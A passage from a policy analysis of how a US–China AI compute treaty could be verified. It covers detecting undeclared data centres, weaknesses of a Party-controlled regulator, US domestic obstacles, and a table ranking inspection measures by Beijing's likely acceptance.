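The timing also matters because a company can copy a finished model and move it elsewhere. Daley argues that if the alarm came after that, the other government would learn what had happened but would get no warning. Monitors would have to raise the alarm during the training run, and the two governments would need to agree in advance how to respond.

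Continuous records don't help with a site that nobody has declared. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably find data centres with about 10,000 H100s, but aren't sure about those with 1,000. *How to Catch a GPU* says the 10,000 figure comes from a single analysis and doesn't establish the smallest site that outsiders could detect. At 2025 prices, 1,000 H100s cost roughly $31 million, which many companies could afford. The best chance of catching a hidden site of that size is to notice chips missing from sales and factory records, so the register may matter more than the inspections.

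The limits would also become outdated quickly. Better algorithms have historically cut the calculations needed for a given level of ability to about a third each year. If that continued for two years, a training run of 10^24 calculations would produce a model as capable as one that takes 9×10^24 today. The draft tries to prevent this by banning some AI research, which would require still more checks, including interviews with researchers.

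### Can a regulator under Party control do the job?

Another proposal relies more on national regulators. *A Narrow Path*, a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, includes a 20-year moratorium on the most powerful models and licences for models above a certain size. Each country would have a regulator with "adequate independence from political decision-making" and the power to stop training runs or even dissolve companies.

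A critic of the plan argues that such a regulator couldn't exist in China. Chinese agencies answer to the Party and often enforce rules in campaigns that follow its current priorities. Under pressure from ministries and companies, a regulator might at first overlook a little under-reporting and later overlook a forbidden model.

Officials in a city with a successful AI company might also delay inspections or influence safety reports to protect it, as some local officials protected polluting factories. The critic mentions the AI company iFlytek in Anhui province and the cloud-computing centres in Guizhou as possible "regional champions". A company might also train several models, each under the limit, and combine them into a more capable one while its paperwork looked correct.

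The critic proposes asking for competence and outside checks instead of independence, as in China's civil nuclear industry. Two Chinese agencies regulate that industry from within Party-led ministries while IAEA inspectors visit some of the facilities. A treaty could also offer local governments training and equipment, which would give outsiders a diplomatically acceptable reason to be there.

This is a sensible answer to the problem of local officials, because a skilled national agency can overrule a city government. Beijing might also welcome foreign inspectors if they found things that a city had hidden from it. Independence matters less when outsiders can check the result. The United States doesn't fully meet the standard of independence either, since its AI testing centre, CAISI, belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs the chip controls.

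The nuclear model is much weaker against cheating by the national government. The inspectors see only a few sites, from a list that China can change. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes how the IAEA combines accounting, inspections, surveillance, satellite images and environmental samples. The samples can reveal undeclared nuclear work, but a deleted training run leaves no such physical traces. Reactors also take years to build, while 1,000 chips could do a forbidden run in a month.

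China would also have to create the agency. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that many Chinese bodies have a stake in AI, but none has clear authority to evaluate the risks of the most advanced models. Even a good agency couldn't keep China in a treaty that its leaders wanted to leave. The critic thinks they would be more likely to want to leave once China can make enough advanced chips of its own.

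### What Washington would have to open

China would almost certainly demand the same access in the United States. American companies have several times as much computing power as Chinese ones, so they would have more sites to declare and more chips to count. Chinese inspectors would visit the largest data centres of Microsoft, Google and OpenAI and see the code and data for new models before training began.

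American companies might lose more from this than Chinese ones, because American methods are generally more advanced. The White House has also accused China-based groups of "industrial-scale" campaigns to copy American models by training on their outputs. A government that believes this would be reluctant to let Chinese inspectors read the training code.

American military and intelligence data centres would come under the treaty as well. Washington could ask for a national security exemption like the one in its 1998 law on chemical inspections. But Beijing could then claim the same exemption and would probably use it for the sites that worried Washington most.

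Washington would face obstacles at home too. If the government took private chips to move them to monitored sites, the Constitution would require it to compensate the owners. A treaty would also need a two-thirds vote in the Senate, which rejected the test ban. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan would give up America's technological lead and risk leaking sensitive information. Any president would find those sacrifices hard to defend, so Washington might reject the most demanding checks before Beijing had to answer.

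### The options in order

The table ranks these checks, starting with those Beijing is most likely to allow. The ranking is based mainly on how much control each check leaves China over the sites and equipment, a factor that mattered a great deal in the past inspections. It assumes that China gets equal access to American sites.

| Check | Likely response | Main reason | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
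| Satellites and other monitoring from outside China | Tolerate | Beijing can't stop it, and the test ban permits it | High |
| Agreed safety tests that each country runs on its own models, with results exchanged | Accept | Chinese staff keep control of the models | Medium |
| Visits by international staff to civilian data centres that China chooses | Accept after bargaining | Similar to its voluntary nuclear safeguards | Medium |
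| Cryptographic proofs using jointly designed software | Accept for civilian models | They reveal little and treat both sides equally | Low |
| Sealed meters and cameras at civilian data centres | Accept if Chinese staff help to build and run them | Similar to the test-ban stations, but they would reveal more | Low |
| Complete register of AI chips | Resist | It would expose smuggled chips and military capacity | Medium |
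| Monitors inside American-made chips | Refuse | Fear of backdoors and remote shutdown | Medium |
| Foreign approval of each large training run | Refuse | A rival could hold back Chinese companies and study their methods | High |
| Short-notice searches of sites that outsiders choose, with no Chinese veto | Refuse | Inspectors could reach military sites | High |

Confidence is low for proofs because no government has had to accept or refuse them at this scale. Chinese academics like the idea, but Beijing might change its mind once its security services study what the software could leak. Confidence is higher for the last two rows because only the performance view gives Beijing much reason to accept such checks. Even that view predicts that Beijing would object to the delay.

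The checks Beijing is most likely to allow are the least able to catch deliberate cheating. Exchanged test results and visits to chosen sites would help two governments that both wanted to follow the rules, but they wouldn't detect 1,000 chips in an undeclared building. These checks may be enough for an agreement on incidents or testing, where a breach would do limited damage, but probably not for one that sets a compute threshold.

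Parallel steps are more realistic for now. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) thinks binding, enforceable agreements are probably out of reach, and recommends that each country improve AI safety separately. Exchanging test results and doing joint research on proofs and meters would fit that approach. Daley notes that scientists spent two decades developing and testing ideas that negotiators later used in the test-ban treaty's monitoring system. He thinks that would be too slow for AI, and suggests short trials in which companies, agencies and independent scientists measure what each tool detects and what information it leaks.

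Strong enough incentives could make Beijing more likely to accept some of the checks in the middle rows of the table, as happened with company audits. American chips are the obvious thing to offer or withhold, but Beijing has been discouraging companies from buying them, so this leverage is probably shrinking. Salib suggests using trade threats instead. These might persuade Beijing to hand over a chip register, but they would be less likely to persuade it to allow inspections of a military data centre, because no past case shows China accepting a search of a site like that, whatever the incentive.
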